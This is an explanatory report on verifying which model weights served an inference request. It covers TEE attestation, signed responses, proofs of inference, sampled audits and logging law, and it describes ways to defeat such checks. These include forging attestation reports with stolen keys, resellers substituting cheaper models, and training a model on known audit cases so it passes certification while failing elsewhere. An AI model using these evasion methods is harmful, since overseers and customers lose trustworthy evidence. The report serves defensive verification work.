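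The hospital also needs to know which software the expected measurement represents. If the provider publishes its source code and a build process that always produces identical files, the hospital can build the software and compute $m$ itself. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that attestation identifies code but doesn't show that it is harmless. A program that forwarded prompts to another company could still have a valid measurement, so somebody has to read the code.

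### Weights that load after the measurement

The hardware measures the software when the virtual machine starts, but the server reads M's 140 gigabytes of weights from a disk afterwards. Suppose the measured software is vLLM with a script that loads whatever is in a folder called "model". The hospital builds the same software and gets the same measurement. If the provider then puts lab/m-mini in the folder, the report will still be valid, because neither vLLM nor the script has changed.

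Tinfoil (2026), another company that sells attested inference, describes a way to close this gap. Its open-source tool, Modelwrap, packs a model's files into a read-only disk image, divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. M would have about 34 million blocks and one 32-byte root. The provider puts the root in the operating system's start-up settings, which the hardware measures. Whenever vLLM reads a block, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks it against the root and returns an error if it doesn't match. To load lab/m-mini instead, the provider would have to change the root, which would change the measurement.

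*Attestable Audit* proposes that the measured server compute the digest of the weights it loads and add it to the attestation evidence. The hospital can trust this digest if it has checked the server's code. This method lets the server load any model and identifies that model in the evidence, whereas a server using Tinfoil's method can load only the model whose root is in its settings.

The root from Modelwrap won't match the digest $D$ in the hospital's register, because the two come from different calculations over the same files. The hospital would have to run Modelwrap on its own verified copy of M and add the root to M's entry.

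Tinfoil's benchmarks suggest that the hash tree would add about 0.8%, or 1.1 gigabytes, to M's size. With the check, loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer when none of the files were already in memory. If M normally loads in 70 seconds, it would take about 126 seconds with the check. The check doesn't slow answers, because the weights are in the graphics processor's memory by then.

For the same reason, dm-verity can't detect changes made to the weights after they are loaded, such as rounding them to 4 bits. The measured settings therefore have to fix the precision, rule out unapproved adapters and block new weights while the server is running.

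If a provider runs a saved 4-bit copy of M, the hospital won't recognise the copy's digest. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a procedure in which a TEE receives the original model in encrypted form, quantises it, computes digests of both versions and includes them in an attestation. The hospital could then confirm that the digest belongs to a quantised copy of M without repeating the conversion.

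### When a gateway ends the encrypted connection

Suppose the overflow provider turns out to be a reseller. It runs a gateway in a TEE and forwards the hospital's requests to another company, which runs the model on ordinary servers. The hospital's encrypted connection ends at the reseller's gateway, which opens a new one to the other company. The hospital can check the reseller's report, but it covers only the program that forwards requests to the model.

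Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a gateway of this kind. The part that handles the text has 851 lines of code and runs in a TEE. The operator's other software runs outside the TEE and handles accounts and billing. The caller's software checks the measurement before it releases any text, and the measured code fixes the addresses the gateway can send that text to. AEGIS added about six milliseconds per request. It prevented the operator from reading prompts or altering answers, but the design assumes that the model provider is honest. With such a reseller, the hospital would know that the 10:42 prompt reached an approved address and that the answer came back unchanged, but not which weights were in use at that address.

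The hospital could instead require the company that runs M to produce a report and the reseller to pass it on. The hospital would then encrypt its prompts with the session key in that report, so the reseller couldn't read them or answer them with another model. But the session has to start at the hospital's gateway, because if the notes application encrypted each prompt directly for the model server, the gateway couldn't read the text either and would log only encrypted data.

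A signed response avoids this problem. The model server uses a private key inside the TEE to sign the request and the answer together:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{request}) \,\|\, H(\text{answer}) \,\|\, n\big).$$

The report contains the matching public key. Both gateways can read and log the text, but neither can change it without invalidating the signature. If the reseller replaced M's draft note with one from lab/m-mini, it couldn't produce a valid $\sigma$. If it added a system prompt, the digest of the request wouldn't match the one the hospital computed.

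The signature proves this only if the measured program signs nothing but M's own answers. If the program signed any text it received, the reseller could write the note with lab/m-mini and send it to the attested machine for a signature.

Some resellers already pass on such evidence. NanoGPT's *TEE Verification* describes addresses where a customer can fetch an attestation report and the signature for a chat response. It also warns that gateways outside the TEE may still see the text, so a hospital that chose this service for privacy would need to ask about every company its text passes through.

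### What to store beside each log record

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that signs separate statements about the model, the inputs and the output. The system computes the model's digest once at start-up and reuses it for every answer. It fixes the inputs before the model runs, then links the output to the inputs, the system prompt and the model's digest. The hospital can store its evidence similarly, with a full set of reports for each session and a signature for each request.

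| What to store | When | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Both processors' complete reports | Each session | To identify the software and the weights |
| The nonce and the time the gateway sent it | Each session | To rule out an old report |
| The chip makers' certificates and lists of withdrawn keys | Each session | To repeat the signature check later |
| The expected measurement and the source code behind it | Each software release | To find out what the measured program did |
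| The root or digest of the weights | Each software release | To find the model in the register |
| The exact request and answer, the signature and the report's ID | Each request | To tie the answer to a session |

The gateway should store the reports themselves, not just an "attestation passed" field, so that the auditor doesn't have to trust the gateway's check. Chutes' *Private inference*, a guide to another attested service, makes a similar distinction. A customer fetches the evidence with a fresh nonce, but the guide requires somebody to verify the signatures, not just the format, before a web page reports that attestation passed.

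Suppose the gateway had verified the provider's reports at 10:30 and stored a signature with the 10:42 answer. The auditor could trace the signature to the session key, the key to the 10:30 report, the report to the root, and the root to M in the register. If the provider had restarted the server at 10:38, the server would have created a new key, and the signature wouldn't match the 10:30 report.

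The nonce lets the gateway check that a report is fresh, but an outsider can't tell when the gateway chose that nonce. So the hospital should put the reports in its tamper-evident log, where the roots it gives to a witness will cover them too.

The provider can't create this evidence afterwards. The hospital's actual 10:42 record has no signature, so the provider couldn't show which model wrote that note even if it adopted attestation the next day.

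### How much it slows the model

In the April 2025 version of their paper, Cai and colleagues measured the overhead of a TEE by running Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with the protection on and off.

| Simultaneous requests | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.23% longer | 15.38% lower |
| 64 | 16.18% longer | 2.88% lower |

A delay of this size would lengthen the 10:42 request's wait for the first token from 0.62 seconds to between 0.68 and 0.72, which a doctor probably wouldn't notice. The loss of speed matters more to the provider, which may need extra hardware, though the loss was small when the server was busy.

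Most of the delay comes from moving data between the ordinary processor and the graphics processor. The machine encrypts the data, copies it through a shared area of memory, and decrypts it on the receiving side (Tinfoil, 2026). A larger model spends longer computing for each transfer, so the relative delay is usually smaller. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1% extra delay for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

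The software also has a large effect on speed. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* found that straightforward use of PyTorch made the model 1.87 times slower. After optimisation, the added delay was about 1% for models with more than 30 billion weights. *OpenPcc* (2026) measured the overhead of the attestation software separately from that of the protected hardware. For Llama 3 8B on an H100, the software overhead was a single-digit percentage of the graphics processor's computing time.

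M at 16 bits is too large for one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The hospital would have to split the weights across at least two processors that exchange data for every token, so it shouldn't assume the 1% figure would apply.

The protection slows a provider much more if it keeps loading and unloading models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), machines that swapped models handled 45% to 70% more work with the protection off, so turning it on would have cut their output by 31% to 41%. A provider that takes occasional overflow for many different models could face this slowdown, because it can't keep them all in memory.

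### What current services let an outsider check

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs requests that are too large for a customer's phone or computer. According to Apple's announcement, which a user reposted on ComputerBase, a device encrypts each request only for servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log. The attestation covers all the code on the server. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* adds that researchers can check the log, download the released software and run it on a Mac with "demonstration models". But Apple doesn't publish the weights of its large server models, so outsiders have no independent copy to compare with the weights in use.

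Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out confidential virtual machines with H100 processors. The customer installs the software and so determines whether the evidence covers the weights. The hospital could rent one of these machines and use Modelwrap to include M's root in the measurement.

| Service | What the evidence covers | Whether an outsider can check the model's digest |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The code on the server, which must match a public release | Not against public weights |
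| Azure and Google confidential machines | The virtual machine and the graphics processor | Yes for M, if the customer adds a check of the weights |
| Tinfoil | The software, its settings and the root of the weights | Yes, for a public model |
| Phala | The operating system, the application and the graphics processor's software | Only if the measured application checks the weights |

For a public model, Tinfoil's service comes closest to what the hospital needs. Anyone can download the same version from Hugging Face, run Modelwrap and compare the resulting root with the one in the attestation report. These descriptions come from the companies, so the hospital should test a service before relying on it. It could ask the provider to load a slightly altered copy of M on a test machine, then confirm that the check fails.

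### Trusting the hardware

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip maker. Someone who obtained the maker's master key, or a government that forced the maker to cooperate, could produce a false report. This is still an improvement for the hospital, because a chip maker gains nothing when an inference provider saves money by running a smaller model. The argument is weaker for Apple's service, because Apple is both the chip maker and the provider. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, describes how the service relies on Apple's own hardware security.

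Physical attacks are a more serious problem. Since 2025, researchers have published several in which someone with physical access to a server extracted secrets from its TEE, sometimes including the keys that sign reports. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against them, and Xie and colleagues exclude them from their security claims. But an inference provider often has physical access to its servers. A provider that stole a signing key could run lab/m-mini and sign a report containing M's root, and every check at the hospital would pass.

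How much this matters depends on why the wrong model might be running. A provider that had loaded the wrong files by mistake wouldn't attack its own hardware to hide the error, so attestation is still strong evidence that no such mistake occurred. At the prices in the gateway's list, the hospital's 2,000 overflow requests cost about $3 a day, so a provider would have little reason to mount a physical attack to defraud this customer alone. It might do so if the same stolen key let it deceive thousands of customers.

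The hospital can reduce the risk by choosing a provider that rents its machines from a large cloud company, because the provider's staff then can't open the servers. It should also reject keys that the chip maker has withdrawn. An occasional replay check could reveal notes from lab/m-mini even if the report was forged, because the check doesn't depend on the chip.

### Closed weights

If the hospital used a closed model, the report could contain a digest of weights that nobody outside the company has. The hospital couldn't tell whether the digest belonged to the advertised model or to a cheaper one.

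Cai and colleagues suggest treating the name of a closed model as an alias for a constant digest. Customers could record the digest on the first day and check that it stayed the same. This would reveal an unannounced change to the weights, and two customers could compare digests to confirm they were getting the same model. It wouldn't reveal that the company had used a cheaper model from the start.

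In *Attestable Audit*, an auditor's program runs inside a TEE, tests the closed weights on a benchmark and produces a certificate that links the score to the weights' digest. If the same digest later appears in a server's report, the customer knows that those weights achieved that score, even though the company never revealed the weights. For the hospital, a score on a medical test might be more useful than the model's name. But the certificate would cover only the settings used in the test, so a company could still serve the same weights with less reasoning and get worse results.

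### Getting providers to adopt it

A customer can't add attestation to somebody else's server. *IMMACULATE* (2026) argues that the cost will limit adoption, because only certain NVIDIA graphics processors support TEEs. Companies that run models on other chips, such as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Inferentia or Huawei's Ascend, would need an expensive redesign. The paper also cites an overhead of about 20% on the H100, which is higher than in most of the tests above.

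A paper on confidential inference by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs discusses both accelerators with built-in support and accelerators connected to a TEE on the ordinary processor. The second design might extend attestation to more kinds of chip, but an accelerator without its own protection presumably couldn't sign a report about itself, so the hospital would have less evidence about where M's computation took place.

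More providers may adopt TEEs to protect privacy than to prove which model answered. Apple and Hazy Research both present TEEs mainly as a way to keep prompts secret from the people who run the servers, and a hospital has the same concern about patients' notes. The hospital could ask for privacy and proof of the model in one contract clause, which would require the provider to run M in a TEE, include the root of the weights in the measurement and sign every answer. If no provider agreed, the hospital could rent a confidential machine and run the overflow itself.

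## Cryptographic commitments and proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference can be checked without a copy of the weights, which a replay check requires, and without trusting a chip maker, which attestation requires. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes its weights without revealing them, and later supplies a proof that those weights produced a particular answer. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary computer. Generating the proof takes much more computation, although the amount has fallen sharply since 2024.

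### How a commitment fixes a secret model

Suppose the hospital is considering a closed model, N. An outside auditor tests N in March, and the hospital wants to be sure in October that N is still answering. At the audit, the company computes

$$c = H(W \,\|\, \rho),$$

where $W$ is N's weights and $\rho$ is a long random number that the company keeps secret. The company publishes $c$, and the auditor signs it together with the test results.

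*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties that $c$ needs. It must be binding, which means that nobody can feasibly find different weights that fit the same $c$, so the company can't switch to a cheaper model and claim that $c$ referred to that model all along. It must also be hiding, which means that $c$ reveals nothing about $W$. The company includes $\rho$ for this reason. Without it, anyone could hash the public weights of lab/m-mini and compare the result with $c$ to find out whether N was lab/m-mini under another name. With $\rho$, the hospital can't tell from $c$ whether N's name or price is justified.

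The company could prove what it committed to by giving $W$ and $\rho$ to a court. That would identify the March weights but not the weights that produced a particular answer in October. To identify those, the company has to send a proof with the answer.

Such proofs could also help developers protect their own models against tampering by insiders, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI.

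### What the proof states

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

$$y = F(W, x, r).$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is a random seed that the provider didn't choose, and $F$ is the exact procedure for running the model. The proof convinces the hospital that the provider knows weights that satisfy this equation and match the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about those weights.

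To make the proof, the provider rewrites the model's computation as equations between whole numbers. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, where each entry in the result is a long sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets the hospital check such a sum without adding up the terms itself.

Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3 and 1 in one row and 4 and 2 in the next, and claims that all four numbers add up to 10. It sends the row totals, 4 and 6. The line $4 + 2X$ passes through these totals at $X=0$ and $X=1$. The hospital picks a random $X$, say 5, where the line gives 14. The provider must now show that the two columns, extended as lines in the same way, also add up to 14 at $X=5$. The first column gives $3+5=8$ and the second gives $1+5=6$, which add up to 14.

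If the provider had claimed a total of 11, it would have needed a false line, such as $5+X$. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so a false claim almost always remains false at a random $X$. Each round halves the number of terms, from four to two in the example. A sum of a billion products takes about 30 rounds, after which the hospital needs only one value computed from the committed numbers.

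Sumcheck suits only functions built from sums and products. For other functions, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance. The provider can also generate the "random" challenges by hashing everything it has sent so far. The hospital then doesn't have to take part and can store the finished proof beside the log record.

A proof doesn't show which machine computed the answer, or when. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a similar claim as one about possessing a valid computation, not about which processor ran it. This limitation matters little for model substitution, because a provider that recomputed the answer with the right weights would still have paid to run the right model.

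### What a proof costs

In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues wrote that a proof for a model the size of Llama 2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a consistent figure for zkLLM, a system from 2024, which took 388 seconds for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. A system that proved a separate run of the model for each new token would need that long per token. Newer systems prove a whole text at once.

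The speeds in the table are the developers' own figures and count both prompt and generated tokens. The figures for zkLLM and Attestable come from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, except zkLLM's checking time, which *Towards Verifiable AI* measured on the smaller model.

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | Under 200 kB | 2.4 seconds (7 billion weights) |
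| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | Not given |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 44 | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds |

Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but the processors, text lengths and security levels differed, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them. Attestable's figures come from a company blog post. Maverick also needs less computation than its size suggests, because it uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token.

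Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds for the same model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving still used 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the same model in vLLM.

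The hospital couldn't use FlashProve for the 10:42 request because the request had 2,252 tokens in total and FlashProve accepts at most 1,024. FlashProve also works only with mixture-of-experts models. By default, each proof covers only one generated token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

Sable covers the whole reply and handles up to 16,384 tokens. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents in rented processor time. M has about twice as many weights as the model he tested. If time and cost rose in proportion, a proof of the 10:42 note would take a little under two minutes and cost about 8 cents, some 50 times the note's price of $0.0015. Proving all 2,000 overflow answers would cost about $150 a day, compared with $3 for the answers, and the proofs would fill hundreds of gigabytes. The hospital could afford to prove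 a sample of notes, or only those in dispute.

Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which is ten days of the hospital's overflow. The leak is harmless for M, whose weights are public. Sable's commitment to an open model is a plain Merkle root, so the hospital can recompute it from its own verified copy.

Proofs are slow partly because graphics processors are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while the equations use whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The provider also has to account for every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers. Short texts take longer to prove per token. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that lengthening a text from 4 to 32 tokens increased the proving time for small GPT-2 models by only about 1.8 times.

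The software that checks proofs can have errors too. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, to prove that their protocol is sound, and they wrote a slow checker in it. But according to Help Net Security, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the fast C++ code all describe the same system.

### Proving a slightly different model

The rounding differences that complicate replay checks are a bigger problem for proofs of inference, because a proof has to match exactly. FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and their proofs apply to that version.

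The replacement changes the answers. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 and the 16-bit original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Test scores changed less. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

Solberg gives FlashProve's rate of disagreement as 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If the disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in a thousand times, even at the lower rate. This is consistent with *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, in which Ticong reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

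The provider therefore can't now make an exact proof for the 10:42 note, even if M wrote it. It would have had to serve the whole-number version that morning, with a seed from the hospital. The safety committee would also have to approve that version, just as it would have to approve M at 8 bits.

Song, an independent researcher, proposes to leave ordinary serving unchanged and prove that a random sample of the computation falls within normal rounding error. At the default settings, a provider could skip or replace just under half of the computation or tokens, respectively, and always pass. Song argues that common forms of cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, would exceed that limit. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315. A proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

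### Proving only the audited requests

*IMMACULATE*, a framework published in February 2026, reduces the cost by requiring proofs for very few requests. It also allows for rounding, so the provider can serve the model normally. It has five steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to a full-precision copy of the model.
2. For every request, the server logs the scores behind each decision, such as which token to select or which part of a mixture-of-experts model to use. It returns a commitment to this log with the answer.
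3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who it is and demands a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model on the same request, making it follow the logged decisions. It measures how far the logged scores are from the full-precision ones, and proves that it did so correctly.
5. The auditor flags the request if too many of the distances are large.

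The server can save space by logging only which options had the highest scores. This takes about 1 kilobyte per token, or roughly 400 kilobytes for the 10:42 answer. The server can delete the log if nobody requests an audit within a set time. The hospital's gateway would store only the short commitment. Because the provider commits to its log before it learns which requests the auditor will choose, it can't rewrite the log afterwards.

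As in a replay check, rounding in an honest run rarely produces large distances. For Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the distance exceeded 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.017% of decisions in normal 16-bit operation. This share rose to 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and to 11% when a model with 8 billion weights replaced the 70-billion-weight model. The next table shows how often the test caught a single altered request, with ranges covering three sets of questions.

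| Claimed model | 8-bit arithmetic | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5.3% to 9.7% | 42% to 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.3% to 3.6% | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0% to 5.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0% to 10.3% | Not tested |

The estimated false-alarm rate was below 1 in 100,000. The researchers tested only a few thousand requests, so they extrapolated this rate from a statistical model of rare events.

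A detection rate of 1% per request is enough if the auditor checks many requests. With about 3,000 audits, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching a provider that used 8-bit arithmetic for a tenth of its traffic. The hospital's overflow is fewer than 3,000 requests a day, so the method suits an auditor who acts for many customers.

*IMMACULATE* assumes that the provider cheats only to save money or to charge more, and does so on at least 10% of requests. It argues that faking the logs wouldn't help such a provider, because anyone who could cheaply compute scores closer to M's would already have a better cheap model to serve. The assumption is reasonable for a reseller that wants to cut costs, but it doesn't cover an attacker who controls the server and changes a few chosen notes, or a provider that cheats only one small customer.

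The framework could also detect a provider that bills for hidden reasoning tokens it never generated, since the proof includes the token count. The researchers argue that this overbilling is mathematically a form of model substitution, but they didn't test it separately.

Normal service slowed by no more than 1%. For audits, the prototype ran the full-precision model inside a TEE on an ordinary processor rather than using a zero-knowledge proof. These audits took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference. The paper presents the framework as one that avoids trusted hardware, but this version still depended on a chip maker. Replacing the TEE with a cryptographic proof would remove that dependence, but the experiments didn't measure the overhead of doing so.

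### Committing to the intermediate values

Baser and colleagues propose TensorCommitments, in which the provider commits to the model's activations for a request instead of producing a full proof. The verifier then requests values from the layers that matter most to the output and checks them against the commitment. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the provider's time, and the verifier's check took 0.12% as long as inference. The verifier doesn't need a graphics processor, so an ordinary hospital workstation could run the check.

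A trusted party has to generate the system's public parameters once and keep the secret behind them hidden. A more serious limit is that the check gives strong evidence only that the provider didn't change its activations after committing to them. The probability of catching a wrong answer depends on which values the verifier requests. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment checks alone "do not establish provenance", so a provider could commit to activations from the wrong model.

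*Towards Verifiable AI* describes another lightweight method that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only some of its values. The method trades some of the cryptographic guarantee for speed, and its proofs are also larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

### When the right model passed the wrong test

If proofs took little computation and every answer came with a valid proof that N produced it, the hospital would still rely on the March audit to know whether N is any good. Luck and colleagues show how a company with a bad model can pass such an audit even when the cryptography is sound.

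In one example, an insurer wants to save money by denying claims. An auditor requires the insurer's model to be accurate, and the insurer knows the test cases in advance. It builds a training set from those cases with their correct answers, then adds many nearly identical cases labelled "deny" around each one. A model trained on this data answers the test cases correctly and denies almost everything else. The insurer then commits to the model and proves its accuracy on the test. Every proof is valid, including any proof that the insurer followed the training procedure correctly.

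In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases from the same population. Similar attacks made unfair models look fair. Standard statistical tests often failed to detect the manipulated training data, because the attacker could add copies of the audit cases until the training and audit data looked alike. Most of these experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. But the danger isn't limited to decision trees, because a language model can also memorise test answers.

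Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of the papers either didn't specify whether the company had to commit before seeing the test data or suggested using public datasets.

Their remedy is to fix the order. The company commits to the model first. The auditor then draws new test cases at random, and the company proves how the committed model performs on them. If the auditor uses $n$ cases and allows a margin of $\delta$, the chance of a misleading result is at most

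$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 cases, the chance that a model's measured error rate differs from its true error rate by more than 2 percentage points is below 0.1%. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and passes models with a measured rate of up to 7%, a model that passes almost certainly has a true error rate below 9%. The auditor can't reuse the cases once the company has seen them.

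Proving many cases for a language model would take a lot of computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that proves how well a committed model performs on texts chosen by an auditor. With its largest model, which has 13 billion weights, proving the main operations for one 512-token text took about 131 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 texts would take one graphics processor about 15 days. Proving time grew more slowly than model size, with a model 104 times larger taking 8.3 times as long.

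For M, the hospital can avoid this expense by running the tests itself. If the safety committee approved M because of its score on a published medical exam, that score may be high only because the developer trained M on the answers. The committee should test M on consultations that resemble the hospital's own cases and were written after the developer released the weights. Without such a test, the doctor wouldn't know whether to trust the 10:42 note, even with a perfect proof that M wrote it.

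## What record-keeping rules require

A record-keeping rule could require a record of events, a record of the model version, or proof of which weights ran. The EU's AI law, the US health privacy law and a new Illinois law on AI safety all require some records. None explicitly requires proof of which weights produced an answer, though a few provisions could support an argument for it.

### The EU AI Act

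Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The Act's definition of high-risk systems refers to uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, and to product laws listed in Annex I, including those on medical devices.

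The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The list does not include the model that made the comparison.

The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires a system's provider to keep these logs for at least six months. A provider, under the Act, is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. For the notes application, that could be the hospital. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system.

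Both duties apply only to logs the organisation itself controls. The hospital doesn't control the load records on the overflow company's servers, and that company may not count as the provider of the notes system. So neither article clearly requires anyone to keep the records that link the 10:42 note to a checkpoint.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed all three articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

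High-risk systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If replacing M counted as a significant change, the hospital would need a history of model versions to show when the exemption ended.

The notes application may not be high-risk. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component, and its preamble excludes systems that only assist users or make a service more efficient. A program that drafts notes for a doctor to check might fall under that exclusion, but one that sets insulin doses probably wouldn't.

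### Does Article 12 cover the model version?

Article 12 arguably requires some record of the model version, and the best argument for this comes from the term "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Suppose the notes application were high-risk, the assessment covered only M, and the overflow company switched to lab/m-mini. If the smaller model made more mistakes, the switch could be a substantial modification, and a log of times and user names wouldn't help anyone identify it.

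A duty to prove that the record is correct is much harder to find. The article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a provider could argue that a logged model name is enough, even if nobody has checked it.

appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* reads the same provision broadly. It links it to unique identifiers for datasets and to a run identifier that lets engineers reconstruct how they produced a model. These records would help to document weight provenance, but they wouldn't show that a server had loaded the resulting checkpoint.

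A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), lists the model's version and configuration among common log contents. The guide isn't legally binding, and its examples are inconsistent. The sample record for an insulin system has the dose and the patient's glucose levels but no model version, while the one for workplace face recognition includes software updates that may affect the system's behaviour.

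*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI. It focuses on how people delegate and oversee tasks. For the hospital, that might mean recording whether the doctor checked and corrected the draft. A log could satisfy even this demanding interpretation without any evidence about the weights.

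Article 26 may require verification more directly. Deployers must take appropriate measures to ensure that they use a system according to its instructions. If the instructions specified M's digest and 16-bit precision, the hospital could hardly comply without a way to check both. But the Act doesn't require the instructions to be that specific. The amended Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which could settle some of these questions.

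### The international logging standard

The amendment's preamble gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. One standard in preparation is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (draft, 2025). National standards bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026.

Its current status is less clear. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication this year. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version.

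The public summaries describe common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. They don't mention model versions or weights. If a vendor claims to comply, the hospital should ask which edition the vendor followed and what that edition requires for identifying a model.

### HIPAA and a vendor's claim

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of health information. Its audit-control standard, in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires organisations to have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient information. A related rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires them to regularly review records such as audit logs. The US health department, HHS (2017), says the main purpose of an audit trail is to record what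 users and applications do.

Aptible, which sells a gateway, tells customers that its log "satisfies the audit logging requirement under HIPAA's audit control standard". The log contains the prompt, the response, the time, the "model used", the key, the token counts and the cost.

The claim is reasonable if it is only about recording requests that pass through the gateway. But the standard applies to every system that contains or uses patient information, including the notes application and any script that calls a model directly. Even with a gateway, the hospital also has to examine the records.

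The audit-control standard doesn't mention models, so a hospital could comply fully even if its log listed "lab/m" beside a note that lab/m-mini had written. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, an article for security executives, recommends logging the model version and calls AI logs critical for meeting reporting requirements under laws such as HIPAA. Logging the version is good advice, but the audit-control standard doesn't require it.

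Aptible keeps its logs for at least six years, but customers can view only the last seven days themselves and have to ask Aptible's support team for anything older. If a dispute arose six weeks after the 10:42 request, the auditor would depend on Aptible's copy unless the hospital had kept its own copy or a digest.

Other parts of the same HIPAA rule could be read more broadly. The hospital may give access to patient information only to people and "software programs" with the right to it. Arguably, then, an unapproved model shouldn't receive any, unless the approved program is taken to be the inference server, whichever weights it has loaded. The hospital must also verify that an entity seeking access is the one it claims to be, but an ordinary security certificate identifying the overflow company's server would probably be enough.

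The integrity standard protects patient information from improper alteration. It is a better reason to keep a tamper-evident log than to check model weights, because a log that contains prompts and notes stores patient information.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois enacted its AI safety law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent annual audits of large AI developers. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The audit requirement wouldn't apply to the hospital or to an overflow company that only runs other developers' models.

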